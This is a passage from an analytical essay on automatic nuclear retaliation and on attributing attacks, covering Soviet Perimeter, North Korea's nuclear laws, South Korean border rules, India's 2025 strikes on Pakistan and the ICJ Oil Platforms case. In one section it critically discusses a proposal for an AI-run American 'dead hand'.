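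Podvig's evidence on this point is stronger than Blair's because it comes from Soviet records of the choice, while Blair inferred a good deal from interviews and from how the equipment could work. But Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. An officer who believes Moscow has been destroyed, and who has instructions to launch once two lights are on, might not use whatever freedom he has.

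### What the conditions leave out

The conditions all concern whether an attack has happened and whether the leaders have survived, not who attacked. A seismic sensor can register an explosion, but French and American warheads produce much the same shock wave. Podvig describes no step at which the reserve post would identify the attacker.

The Soviet Union mostly presumed that the attacker would be the United States. In one document that Podvig cites, the military expected to lose about 85 percent of its mobile launchers in an attack and to hit 80 targets in the United States with the rest. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons by the 1980s, but the presumption was still fair, since only the United States had enough missiles to be the obvious suspect in an attack that silenced the General Staff and every other channel. The crisis that led to the preliminary command would also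 have suggested who the attacker was. But if a third country had attacked Moscow during a Soviet-American crisis, the Soviet Union would probably have blamed the United States.

Radars and satellites can help identify an attacker by showing where a missile came from, but they can also give a false origin. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, demonstrating his equipment to a visiting party official, ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. It lasted for some minutes, until the early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Nobody activated the retaliation procedure.

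### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983 a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The warning went up the chain of command automatically and apparently reached the General Staff. The satellites had been in formal service for only nine months.

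The crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or the software, but the picture from the satellites' sensors did not confirm the launch. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, reported that the alarm was false. By his own account, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he did not believe the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

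Podvig thinks the standard story, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. Other officers would probably have recognised the error, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on the warning. If it had acted, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage, and everyone would then have waited for explosions that would not have come.

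So the procedure would probably have exposed the mistake even if Petrov had believed his computer. Waiting would still have carried some risk, because the preliminary command would also have authorised the reserve post to launch. While that command was in force, a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could have been disastrous. But that combination was very unlikely, and waiting was much less dangerous than firing on the satellites' report.

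A rule to launch automatically after a "missile attack" warning, provided that the equipment passed its checks, would have started a war that night. A designer could have written a better rule by also requiring a match with the picture or a minimum number of missiles. But Petrov also allowed that the system might be unreliable in ways nobody had found yet, and the people who wrote the software would have struggled to account for that in a rule.

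Human judgement did not always work either. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as an error, but a divisional centre put its unit on alert. A failure rate of about one in thirty is tolerable when the result is an unnecessary alert, but much less so when a lone reserve post can order a nuclear strike.

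Petrov also doubted the alarm because he expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig lists that expectation as one reason Soviet officers dismissed false alarms so readily. During a war, the same expectation would have made the alarm look more credible.

### Russian doctrine and an American proposal

Russia now publicly allows for a faster response. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", a much wider category that includes aircraft.

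Podvig reads these passages as permission to launch on warning, but doubts that it has become the preferred option. The government may have wanted to make potential attackers less certain about its plans, and the Soviet reasons for waiting still apply. If Russia relied on launch on warning, it would lose the check that mattered most in 1983 and might have to guess the attacker. Unlike a missile from a silo in North Dakota, which is American, one from a submarine in the North Atlantic could be American, British or French.

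Russian politicians also use Perimeter's reputation. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chair of Russia's security council, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump over Ukraine. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*. Medvedev's remark is not evidence of whether or how the system works today.

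In August 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an essay on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and order it. They suggested an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses fixed in advance. This went further than Perimeter, which was meant for a country whose leaders were gone, since Lowther and McGiffin were mainly concerned with a president who was alive but short of time.

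Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea the following month. He wanted the technology almost everywhere in the department, but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Several governments have since made the same exception in political pledges. Luke O'Brien also argued against an American dead hand in a reply on the same website.

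The critics have the stronger case. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an attacker cannot easily find, so a president who is short of time can let the attack land and answer it later, much as Soviet planners intended to. If the president might die, the older remedy is a successor or a commander authorised in advance to retaliate. An automated system would also have to recognise a kind of attack that has never happened, so its designers could train and test it only on simulations. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a warning period of a few minutes makes the president's own decision a poor safeguard, but that is a reason to rely less on decisions made in those minutes.

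### North Korea's automatic clause

Waiting is riskier for North Korea. It had roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons by July 2026, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), an article on the North Korea-focused website 38 North. Its warning system is weak, and Kim Jong Un alone controls the arsenal. South Korea openly plans for strikes on the North's missiles and leaders. Its Kill Chain plan provides for a pre-emptive attack if a North Korean launch seems imminent, and its Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan would target the leadership.

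On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces. Article 3 gives Kim "all decisive powers" over the weapons and sets up a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to assist him. It also says that if hostile forces attack and put the nuclear command and control system "in danger", North Korea will respond with a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. No earlier North Korean law had contained such a provision (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

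Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means in practice.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares five ways Kim could ensure that a launch order outlives him, such as naming a line of successors or giving generals conditional permission to fire. According to the article, the law most closely resembles an order that Kim prepares or records himself and gives to commanders when he fears an attack, telling them to strike targets he has already chosen. This suits a ruler who distrusts his generals, because only he decides to use nuclear weapons. However, the law also mentions the command organisation's help throughout the process, so people would still be involved.

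Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that reading predelegation into the clause would be excessive. He thinks North Korea is likely to try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected a simpler arrangement for now. He told Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, that a senior party official might release the weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed in a conflict.

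Panda's suggestion and the prepared order are easier to believe than a network of sensors, because either needs only loyal officers, working radios and a sealed envelope. If the system works that way, the response is automatic in the sense that nobody reconsiders the plan, but a person still judges whether the conditions have been met.

### What changed in 2026

North Korea's parliament passed a provision for automatic retaliation in September 2022, but in May 2026 several news outlets reported that the country had just introduced one. Financial Express and other outlets quoted the 2022 sentence as if it came from a revised Article 3 of the nuclear law. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) and Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response* both attributed the news to the *Telegraph*.

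The reports had conflated an ordinary law with the constitution. Parliament did revise the constitution in March 2026, and the South Korean government released the text in early May. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The article does not require an automatic launch. North Korea itself published the constitution in November, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that the text matched the changes already known.

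The mistake was understandable. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of his government earlier in the year, and Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called this a "wake-up call" for Kim. The strikes may well explain why delegation went into the constitution in March, but they cannot explain the earlier clause, which was already three and a half years old.

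It is less clear how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War considers it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command, and suggests that Kim may be loosening control because his launchers are now more dispersed. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes it as highly probable that the article only made public a plan that had existed for years. Both could be right, because the 2022 clause provides for carrying out Kim's own plan and leaves no choice to anyone else. Permission to delegate is therefore new in the published texts, even if officers had already been rehearsing it.

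Under Article 89, Kim "may" delegate authority, so nobody else has it until he does. If he dies first, there is no authority to inherit, and the automatic clause covers that case. If he delegates before an attack, the command organisation will hold predelegated authority, and its members could consider who had attacked and how to respond. The published article sets no conditions for using that authority.

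### Whom the strike would hit, and when

A fuller version of the 2022 clause, which We Are The Mighty quotes, identifies the targets as the hostile forces "including the starting point of provocation and the command". As written, this requires evidence of where the attack began. But the strike is also meant to be immediate and to follow a plan made beforehand. A plan written in 2022 could identify the starting point of an attack in 2027 only if the planners assumed they knew who would launch it.

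Lankov expects any retaliation to be aimed at the United States because he sees no likelihood of a South Korean attack, according to the Greek news report *Εντολή Κιμ να πατηθεί το κουμπί των πυρηνικών σε περίπτωση που δολοφονηθεί*, published by Flash. But North Korean forces have practised simulated nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* adds Japan as a possible target because of its alliance with Washington. North Korea might therefore respond to an American attack by striking Seoul, or to a South Korean attack by striking American bases, much as the United States, under its Furtherance instructions, would have struck China in response to a Soviet attack.

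The trigger is also broader than the Soviet one.

| | Soviet reserve command post, as Podvig describes it | North Korea's 2022 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of attack | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | An attack by hostile forces, which need not be nuclear |
| State of the leadership | Contact lost with both the leaders and the General Staff | Command system "placed in danger" |
| Activation | Preliminary command from the leaders | Not stated |
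| Who judges | Somebody in the chain of command | Not stated |
| Target | Planned targets, chiefly in the United States | "Hostile forces", including the origin of the attack and its command |

The first two rows matter most. A separate part of the law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons in response to nuclear or non-nuclear attacks on the leadership, and CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* notes that an imminent attack can be enough. The automatic clause does not define "danger". A bomb on Kim's bunker would surely count, but it is harder to say whether the clause covers a cyber intrusion into a military network, the jamming of a radio link, or an air raid on a telephone exchange that carries both nuclear and ordinary traffic. In a conventional war, the allies would probably do all of these within days, whether or not they meant to threaten the nuclear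 forces.

Contact could also be lost without any hostile cause. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile launchers sent to remote areas for protection may lose touch with headquarters. An officer whose radio goes silent in a mountain valley would face the same difficulty as the American commander in the Atlantic in 1959, probably with fewer channels to try.

Kim usually travels in an armoured train. If it exploded and killed him during an American and South Korean military exercise, it might be unclear whether the cause was a missile, a bomb planted by a rival, or a faulty fuel tank. The clause in North Korea's law applies only to an attack by hostile forces, although ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* reported that the weapons would be launched if the leader were eliminated "for any reason". A heart attack would not qualify, and a coup would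 qualify only if it were blamed on foreigners.

Somebody would therefore have to establish the cause of death quickly. Under Panda's arrangement, this would be a senior official who might also hope to succeed Kim. An official who wanted to survive would have good reason to call the explosion an accident. One who had planted the bomb might prefer to accuse the Americans, though he would risk his own destruction. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* explains that Kim may not have chosen a successor in advance to handle this because an heir apparent can become a rival.

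The same article suggests that North Korea might store warheads and missiles separately in peacetime and bring them together only in a crisis. If so, this safeguard would leave time to investigate a leader's unexplained death in peacetime. But the law requires the forces to be ready to launch in any circumstances. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor and former presidential adviser, warns that this readiness and the automatic clause together raise the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation.

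### The case for deterrence

Both arrangements are meant to remove the advantage of killing the leaders first. If the United States had believed in the 1970s that one strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal, it might have been tempted to launch one in a crisis. Panda describes a similar message from Kim, that killing North Korea's leaders would not spare South Korea and the United States from nuclear retaliation.

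Veterans of the Perimeter project also told Thompson, in a passage that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces, that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. They argued that a leader who believes he must fire now or never is likely to fire on a doubtful warning, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed. Yarynich gave the example of a radar signal that might be missiles or geese. The leaders could switch Perimeter on, then switch it off if the signal turned out to be geese.

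This is the best argument for any arrangement of this kind, because it would reduce false alarms as well as deter attack. The argument depends on two features of the Soviet procedure. The order could be given only after nuclear explosions, which are much easier to confirm than distant launches, and enough missiles had to survive the explosions. Without these features, switching the system on would only move the hasty decision from the leader to somebody else.

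It also does not depend on publicity, since Soviet leaders knew about Perimeter even if nobody else did. An enemy has to know about the system to be deterred by it, but Podvig finds that the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States. Perimeter became public knowledge only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. One idea was to warn the adversary whenever the automatic mode was active, which would have solved this problem, but that mode never came into use.

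North Korea, by contrast, published its threat in advance. Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute in Seoul told the Taipei Times (2022) that Kim needs no law to launch a nuclear strike, so North Korea announced the principles to justify nuclear use beforehand. The published clause may well make planners in Washington or Seoul more hesitant to attack Kim, but how much depends on whether they believe the order would get through. 38 North's 2022 article doubts that the system would work under the stress of war, and warns that if Kim shares those doubts, he may feel he has to use his weapons early or lose them. He would then lack the reassurance that Yarynich thought Perimeter gave Soviet leaders.

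Neither arrangement deters an attacker who expects someone else to be blamed. A state or faction that wanted war between North Korea and the United States could exploit the automatic clause. It would only need to endanger Kim's command system, and North Korea would then strike the target set in its pre-arranged plan.

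## Conventional attacks with a presumed sponsor: South Korea in 2010 and India in 2025

When a South Korean warship sinks off the Korean coast or gunmen kill tourists in Indian Kashmir, North Korea or Pakistan becomes the chief suspect before anyone has examined the evidence. The government survives conventional attacks like these and stays in contact with its forces, so it can investigate before it retaliates.

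South Korea suffered two attacks in 2010, eight months apart. It investigated the first for two months and never retaliated with force, but it fired back within minutes of the second.

### The sinking of the Cheonan

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* broke in two and sank in the Yellow Sea, killing 46 sailors. Nobody had seen an attacker. The government formed a Joint Civil-Military Investigation Group, which announced its main findings on 20 May. According to The Korea Times (2010), 73 investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden produced the full report, which was published in September.

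The group first had to establish that there had been an attack. According to an extract from the report on the website of the bookseller Yes24, the group ruled out a grounding because the hull had none of the long cuts and scratches that running aground leaves, the sonar dome underneath was undamaged, and the area had no known reefs. The investigators concluded that about 250 kilograms of explosive had gone off in the water, three metres to the left of the gas turbine room and six to nine metres down.

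They had four main reasons to blame North Korea, which London Korean Links and Arms Control Wonk (2010) set out:

- On 15 May a dredging ship recovered propellers, a motor and a steering section from the site. They matched drawings of the CHT-02D, a torpedo in North Korea's export brochures.
- Somebody had written "No. 1" on one part by hand in Korean. A North Korean torpedo that the South had found seven years earlier carried the same marking.
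- A few small submarines and their mother ship had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it.
- The submarines of other neighbouring countries were all in or near their home ports.

The torpedo parts pointed to North Korea as the manufacturer, but North Korea offered the weapon for sale, so the parts alone could not prove who had fired it. The case for a North Korean submarine rested on ship movements, which were known from intelligence that outsiders could not check. Sweden, the one participant that had not fought against North Korea in the Korean War, worked on the forensic evidence but did not contribute to the finding that named the attacker. An intelligence task force from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia made that finding. The official summary nevertheless said there was "no other plausible explanation".

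North Korea denied involvement and offered to send its own investigators. The South Korean civic group PSPD sent its doubts to the members of the United Nations Security Council (DOAM, 2010). Critics asked how handwritten ink had survived an explosion that burned off paint, and whether the white powder on both the hull and the torpedo was explosive residue. *Rush to Judgment* found inconsistencies in the official investigation and called for a new team to start over.

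These objections weaken the link between the recovered parts and the explosion more than they weaken the conclusion that a torpedo sank the ship. North Korea remains by far the most likely culprit, and nearly everybody had suspected it on the first day. But after two months of work, dozens of specialists had produced a strong circumstantial case that a sceptic could still dispute.

The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korean attack on South Korea* quotes President Lee Myung-bak promising "resolute countermeasures". In June he took the case to the Security Council, which condemned the attack without directly saying who had carried it out.

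### Thirteen minutes at Yeonpyeong

On 23 November 2010 North Korean artillery and rockets hit Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, and killed four people. The shells came from the North Korean coast, so it was clear who had fired them.

South Korean guns on the island fired back 13 minutes later. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2010) reports that the howitzers could have fired sooner, but their crews had orders to call headquarters for permission first. That call and the discussion it set off among alarmed officers took up most of the 13 minutes. By the time the South Koreans fired, the North Koreans had moved their rocket launchers.

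The delay embarrassed the government because it had already changed the rules to prevent such a delay. In August the North had fired about 110 shells near the border, about ten of which landed on the southern side. The South had not fired back, because its rule at sea was to hold fire unless the North kept shooting after three warnings. Two weeks later Kim Tae-young, the defence minister, told parliament that his forces would now answer such fire with artillery. Daum's *'S. Korea would immediately respond to N.K. artillery fire'* adds that the rule on land was already to return fire with two to three times the North's firepower.

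When the shelling began in November 2010, South Korea had already decided how it would respond, but its crews lost time because it had not decided who could order the response.

### Act first, report afterwards

Within a week the defence ministry promised field commanders more freedom to decide how hard to hit back, according to UPI (2010). *Defense minister vows to invoke self-defense right* (Jung, 2010) reports that in December the new defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, went further, announcing that South Korea would invoke its right of self-defence separately from the rules of the United Nations Command, the American-led body that oversees the 1953 armistice. The next day he told front-line commanders to act first and report afterwards, and said self-defence could extend to the place in North Korea that an attack came from. The United Nations Command's rule was to respond with the same weapon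 in the same quantity. Yang, in *Will Every Issue Become a Dispute Over 'North Korea-Originated Response'?*, reports that in March 2012 Kim told marines on Yeonpyeong to return up to ten times the enemy's fire.

By August 2011 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were writing the idea into their operational plans. In an article reposted by Pacific Sentinel (2011), an official said the forces would strike both the source of an attack and the units supporting it.

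This is predelegation, with two limits that Eisenhower's instructions only partly shared. The commander can fire only in response to enemy fire, and he must aim at its source. He can locate that source with radar and observers, without first working out who is responsible. On the Korean peninsula, the location is nearly enough to identify the attacker, because only the North Korean army has artillery north of the line.

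It is harder to tell whether the fire was deliberate. South Korean border troops have fired heavy machine guns by accident, and the army has then broadcast an explanation to the North to keep the incident from escalating. This works only if North Korean officers wait for the explanation, and under a rule to act first they would already have shot back.

The Council on Foreign Relations warned that giving lower-level officers looser rules could lead South Koreans to fire on their own side. Incheon, one of the world's busier airports, lies close to the border. American commanders in Korea also worried about an escalation that nobody could control.

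### The border in 2026

South Korea keeps its full rules secret, so it is unclear whether they still include Kim's formula word for word. His successors still talk much as he did. In August 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told front-line troops to respond "firmly and reflexively", according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister stresses 'immediate' readiness after arms protocol lapse* (2026).

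Ahn spoke after a corps commander had used his discretion in the opposite direction. The commander had ordered border posts to keep ammunition belts beside their heavy machine guns instead of in them, to prevent accidental shots. The remote-controlled guns stayed loaded. The Joint Chiefs learned of this from the press, according to *북한군 실전 뛰는데, 한국군 실탄빼고 ‘빈총’ GP경계…거꾸로 가나?* (2026), an article in the Seoul daily 서울신문. On 30 July, the army ordered the guns reloaded.

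That same day, troops of the same corps nearly shot down a drone that the United States Marines were flying near the border at Paju during an exercise. An American officer had texted the flight plan the day before instead of formally requesting approval, and the South Korean who received it replied that there were no restrictions and told nobody. 서울신문 reports that the corps therefore classed the drone as unidentified and declared the alert for a North Korean drone. The two militaries had arranged flights by text message for some time, which had worked because earlier flights had stayed lower. Presuming that an unknown drone near the border is North Korean is usually sensible, but here, after a clerical failure, it nearly led troops to shoot down an ally's drone.

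The response to North Korean soldiers who cross the land border is more gradual. South Korean troops broadcast a warning as the soldiers approach, fire warning shots once they cross, and then push them back, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026), which reports 17 crossings in 2025. The South Korean military says it coordinates these steps with the United Nations Command.

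The steps have stayed the same, but North Korea's reaction to them has changed. In late September 2026 it threatened to retaliate if South Korean rounds landed on its side. By 19 October it was calling the warning shots themselves a threat to its soldiers. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification said this raises the risk of a clash even if South Korean troops follow their procedures exactly (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*).

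Hidden attacks are still investigated before any response. On 21 September 2026 two mines exploded about ten metres south of the border and injured three South Korean soldiers. The defence ministry kept every possibility open and made its response depend on the findings. Laboratory tests found TNT on the soldiers' armour but none of the steel fragments that South Korean mines scatter, and searchers dug up an unexploded North Korean plastic mine nearby. The Korea Times' *Questions remain over when NK mines were planted in DMZ* (2026) reports that North Korea called the affair a "staged farce", in effect accusing the South of a false flag.

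After two weeks the South Korean military concluded that North Korean troops had laid the mines, but it had more trouble establishing when. *Seoul concludes North Korea responsible for DMZ land mine explosions* (Jung, 2026) puts it within the previous 12 months, while *Defense minister rejects criticism of passivity, vows firm stance on provocations* (Choi, 2026) puts it at least 12 months before the blast. The date bears on whether anyone meant to hit that particular patrol. The response did not depend on the date, because South Korea only demanded an apology and cleared the mines on its own side of the line, which the defence minister called a "firm response".

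### Pahalgam and the strikes of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. Within a day it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the rivers the two countries share, but it waited 15 days before using force.

*Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026) describes official accounts that India released in 2026. In these accounts, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked at once who was responsible and wanted a "big, impactful" response, and intelligence traced the attackers to Pakistan. On the morning of the strikes, India's foreign secretary said publicly that investigators had found communications between the attackers and Pakistan. He also cited a claim of responsibility by the Resistance Front, which India regards as a cover name for the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba.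 The Resistance Front had by then withdrawn the claim.

India published little of its evidence. Pakistan denied any part in the attack and offered to cooperate with a neutral inquiry, but India did not take up the offer. The evidence satisfied the Indian cabinet but would probably not have met the standard of proof in the *Oil Platforms* judgment.

The gunmen were still at large. Indian forces killed three Pakistanis in Kashmir months later and identified them as the attackers, according to Indian Defense News' *From Pahalgam To Ops Sindoor* (2026). If that is right, India was correct about the men's nationality, but this would not show that the Pakistani state had sent them.

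Before dawn on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, including the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group. It called the operation Sindoor and described it as measured and "non-escalatory". Pakistan replied with drones and missiles along India's entire western border. Indian forces then attacked Pakistani air defences and, on the night of 9 May, 11 air bases. Rediff's *How Operation Sindoor Changed Security Doctrine* (2026) notes that these were the first Indian military operations in Pakistan's Punjab province since the 1971 war. The fighting stopped on the evening of 10 May.

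India had chosen its first targets to punish militants and spare the Pakistani army, but that distinction held for only a few hours. Although Pakistan's generals disputed who was behind the Pahalgam attack, they knew India had bombed Punjab. An uncertain attribution had started the exchange, but each side was now responding to an attack whose source was clear, so the fighting between the two nuclear powers no longer depended on whether the original attribution was correct.

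### A doctrine about sponsors

Modi laid down three principles in a televised address on 12 May, which the Indian Prime Minister's Office published. India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and would not differentiate between "the government sponsoring terrorism and the masterminds of terrorism". His government also declared that it would treat any future act of terror as an act of war.

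Raja Mohan (2025), in *India's New Counter-terror Doctrine*, saw the doctrine as transforming a policy that had long favoured restraint. Harsh Pant of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, told Rediff that the doctrine continued the approach of the 2016 cross-border raid and the 2019 air strike at Balakot.

The Indian wording does not quite create a presumption that Pakistan is responsible for an attack. Kennedy's 1962 declaration on Cuba made a missile's launch site enough to blame Moscow, but Modi's third principle applies to a government that sponsors terrorism, so somebody still has to find that it did. The principle removes a defence that Pakistan might otherwise use, that it supported a group but did not order the attack. The "act of war" statement does not specify whose war it would be. Most Indians would in practice assume it was Pakistan's, and the presumption would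 come from that assumption.

### The Delhi explosion as a test

Six months later, on 10 November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed at least 13 people. The cabinet called it a "heinous terror incident" by "antinational forces", according to Al Jazeera's *India has called the Delhi blast an ‘act of terror’* (2025). That met the first half of the doctrine, but the government did not accuse Pakistan or carry out a strike.

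The evidence may be part of the reason. The bomber and a suspected accomplice came from Indian-administered Kashmir. The Diplomatic Insight's *Terror, Doctrine, and Diplomacy* cites early intelligence that the support came from networks in Afghanistan and that the plotters had organised and radicalised themselves locally. Yet CSIS's *Understanding the Red Fort Attack in New Delhi* reports the allegation that Jaish-e-Mohammed was behind the attack, to avenge ten relatives of its leader, Masood Azhar, killed in Operation Sindoor. A government looking for grounds to strike could have cited that allegation. The Caravan's *Why Modi did not go on a Pakistan-bashing spree* contrasts Modi's silence with his readiness to punish Pakistan after attacks in 2016, 2019 and April 2025.

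Ajai Sahni, who runs a database on terrorism in South Asia, gave a simpler explanation in Al Jazeera's *No blame* (2025). He called the doctrine "a trap of one's own creation" because voters would expect a war if the government named Pakistan. Dutta (2025), in *India holding back on blaming Pakistan for Delhi blast*, interviewed analysts who stressed the diplomatic damage from the May strikes.

On either account, Modi formally kept his promise by declining to make the finding that would have triggered it. Syria did something similar when it chose not to accuse Israel of bombing its reactor. Having publicly committed to a response, Modi could still decide whether to attribute the attack to Pakistan. This discretion is a useful safeguard, but it exists only while a person with political judgement decides what to conclude from the evidence. A program instructed to strike whenever the probability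 of Pakistani sponsorship passed some figure would calculate that probability and act on the result.

One case does not show that the doctrine will never bind. A massacre with a surviving Pakistani gunman would be much harder to leave unattributed than a car bombing by a local man. Operation Sindoor has never officially ended, and in October 2026 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, promised an even stronger response to any future attack from Pakistan (The New Indian Express, *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response*, 2026).

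Donald Trump's declaration about Yemen also did not work as a binding rule. On 17 March 2025, two days after the United States began bombing the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, he announced that he would treat every shot they fired as a shot from Iran. The Houthis kept firing at American ships, but the United States did not attack Iran and continued bombing Yemen until it agreed a ceasefire with the Houthis in May. American bombers hit Iran in June, but the stated reason was its nuclear programme.

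### Deterring sponsors, and handing others a trigger

The case for blaming sponsors in advance is that they can otherwise benefit from violence without being punished for it. A state that arms a militant group can deny each attack, and the victim can rarely prove who gave the order. If the victim announces that it will hold the sponsor responsible without such proof, denials no longer protect the sponsor, and it has to restrain the groups it arms. *The thin red line*, an editorial that the Hindustan Times published a year after Sindoor, argues that the doctrine has probably changed Pakistan's calculations, and Pant credits it with "some success" in making the consequences of terrorism more severe.

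By September 2026 a contributor to the same newspaper was less hopeful. Hindustan Times' *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026) concludes that Pakistan would apparently risk another such operation.

How well the presumption deters depends on how many attacks the sponsor can prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim who waits for proof punishes a state for 60 percent of the attacks it sponsors and never for anyone else's. The state can then cut its risk of a strike from 60 percent to zero by giving up sponsorship. If the victim instead blames the state for every attack, sponsoring one makes a strike certain, but a state that sponsors none still faces a strike whenever another group attacks. If the chance of that is 20 percent, restraint lowers the state's risk by 80 percentage points, and the presumption deters more than waiting for proof would. If the chance is 70 percent,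 restraint lowers the risk by only 30 points, and the presumption deters less.

North Korea is near the favourable end, since few others could shell the South from North Korean territory. Pakistan is much further from it. Pakistan has some influence over the groups that attack India, but Kashmir also has its own militants, and even a group that Pakistan once supported may act for its own reasons. If Jaish-e-Mohammed did bomb Delhi to avenge Azhar's family, its motive came from India's earlier strikes.

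A group that wants India and Pakistan to fight could exploit the doctrine. It would only need to kill enough people in a way that resembles past attacks, and India would launch air strikes on Pakistan. The group would not need to forge evidence if Indian voters already blamed Pakistan. The main obstacles to such a plan are the two weeks India took before striking in 2025 and its refusal to name a sponsor that November. Both were possible because India's leaders were free to hesitate.

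The presumption may also be making the evidence worse. *Operation Sindoor effect* (Nanjappa, 2026) cites an unnamed Indian official who says that since the strikes, Pakistan's intelligence service has hidden its part in attacks by running its agents through Al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The official has an obvious interest in saying so, though a sponsor under threat would have good reason to do it. If the claim is true, an investigator who traces the next attack to an Al-Qaeda handler will not know whether the handler was working for Pakistan or only for Al-Qaeda.

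## The Oil Platforms judgment and the law of mistaken retaliation

India's cabinet judged for itself whether its evidence against Pakistan justified air strikes, but the United States once had to defend a similar judgement in court. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in response to a missile and a mine that the United States blamed on Iran. Iran sued, and in 2003 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either.

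The Court could hear the case only because a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce between Iran and the United States let either country bring disputes about the treaty before it. Iran argued that destroying the platforms had violated the treaty's guarantee of free commerce. The United States relied on an exception for measures necessary to protect its "essential security interests". The Court decided that such measures could include armed force only if the force was lawful self-defence, so it had to rule on the evidence used to justify attacking the platforms.

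### The missile

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and neutral ships in the Gulf faced missiles, gunboats and mines. The *Sea Isle City* was a Kuwaiti tanker that had switched to the American flag to get a naval escort. On 16 October 1987 it had just finished a voyage when a missile hit it near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew.

Three days later four American destroyers approached the Reshadat platforms. They radioed a warning, the Iranians left, and the Americans almost completely destroyed one platform. They then severely damaged a second, which they had not planned to attack, as a "target of opportunity".

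The United States said that Iran had fired a Chinese-made Silkworm missile from the Fao peninsula, part of which Iran had captured from Iraq. The ICJ found fault with each piece of evidence.

| American evidence | The Court's objection |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs of alleged Iranian launch sites on Fao | The pictures were not clear enough to show that launch equipment was there |
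| Analysis of Silkworm fragments from similar attacks earlier in 1987 | Nobody had recovered pieces of this missile, so its type was unproven |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile pass overhead minutes before the ship was struck | He gave his statement ten years later, had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic text omitted the missile's direction |
| A threat by Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, three months earlier to attack the United States if it did not leave the region | A threat does not show who carried out a later attack |
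| Shipping organisations and a defence journal that blamed Iran | The Court could not tell what they had relied on, and many reports may come from one source |

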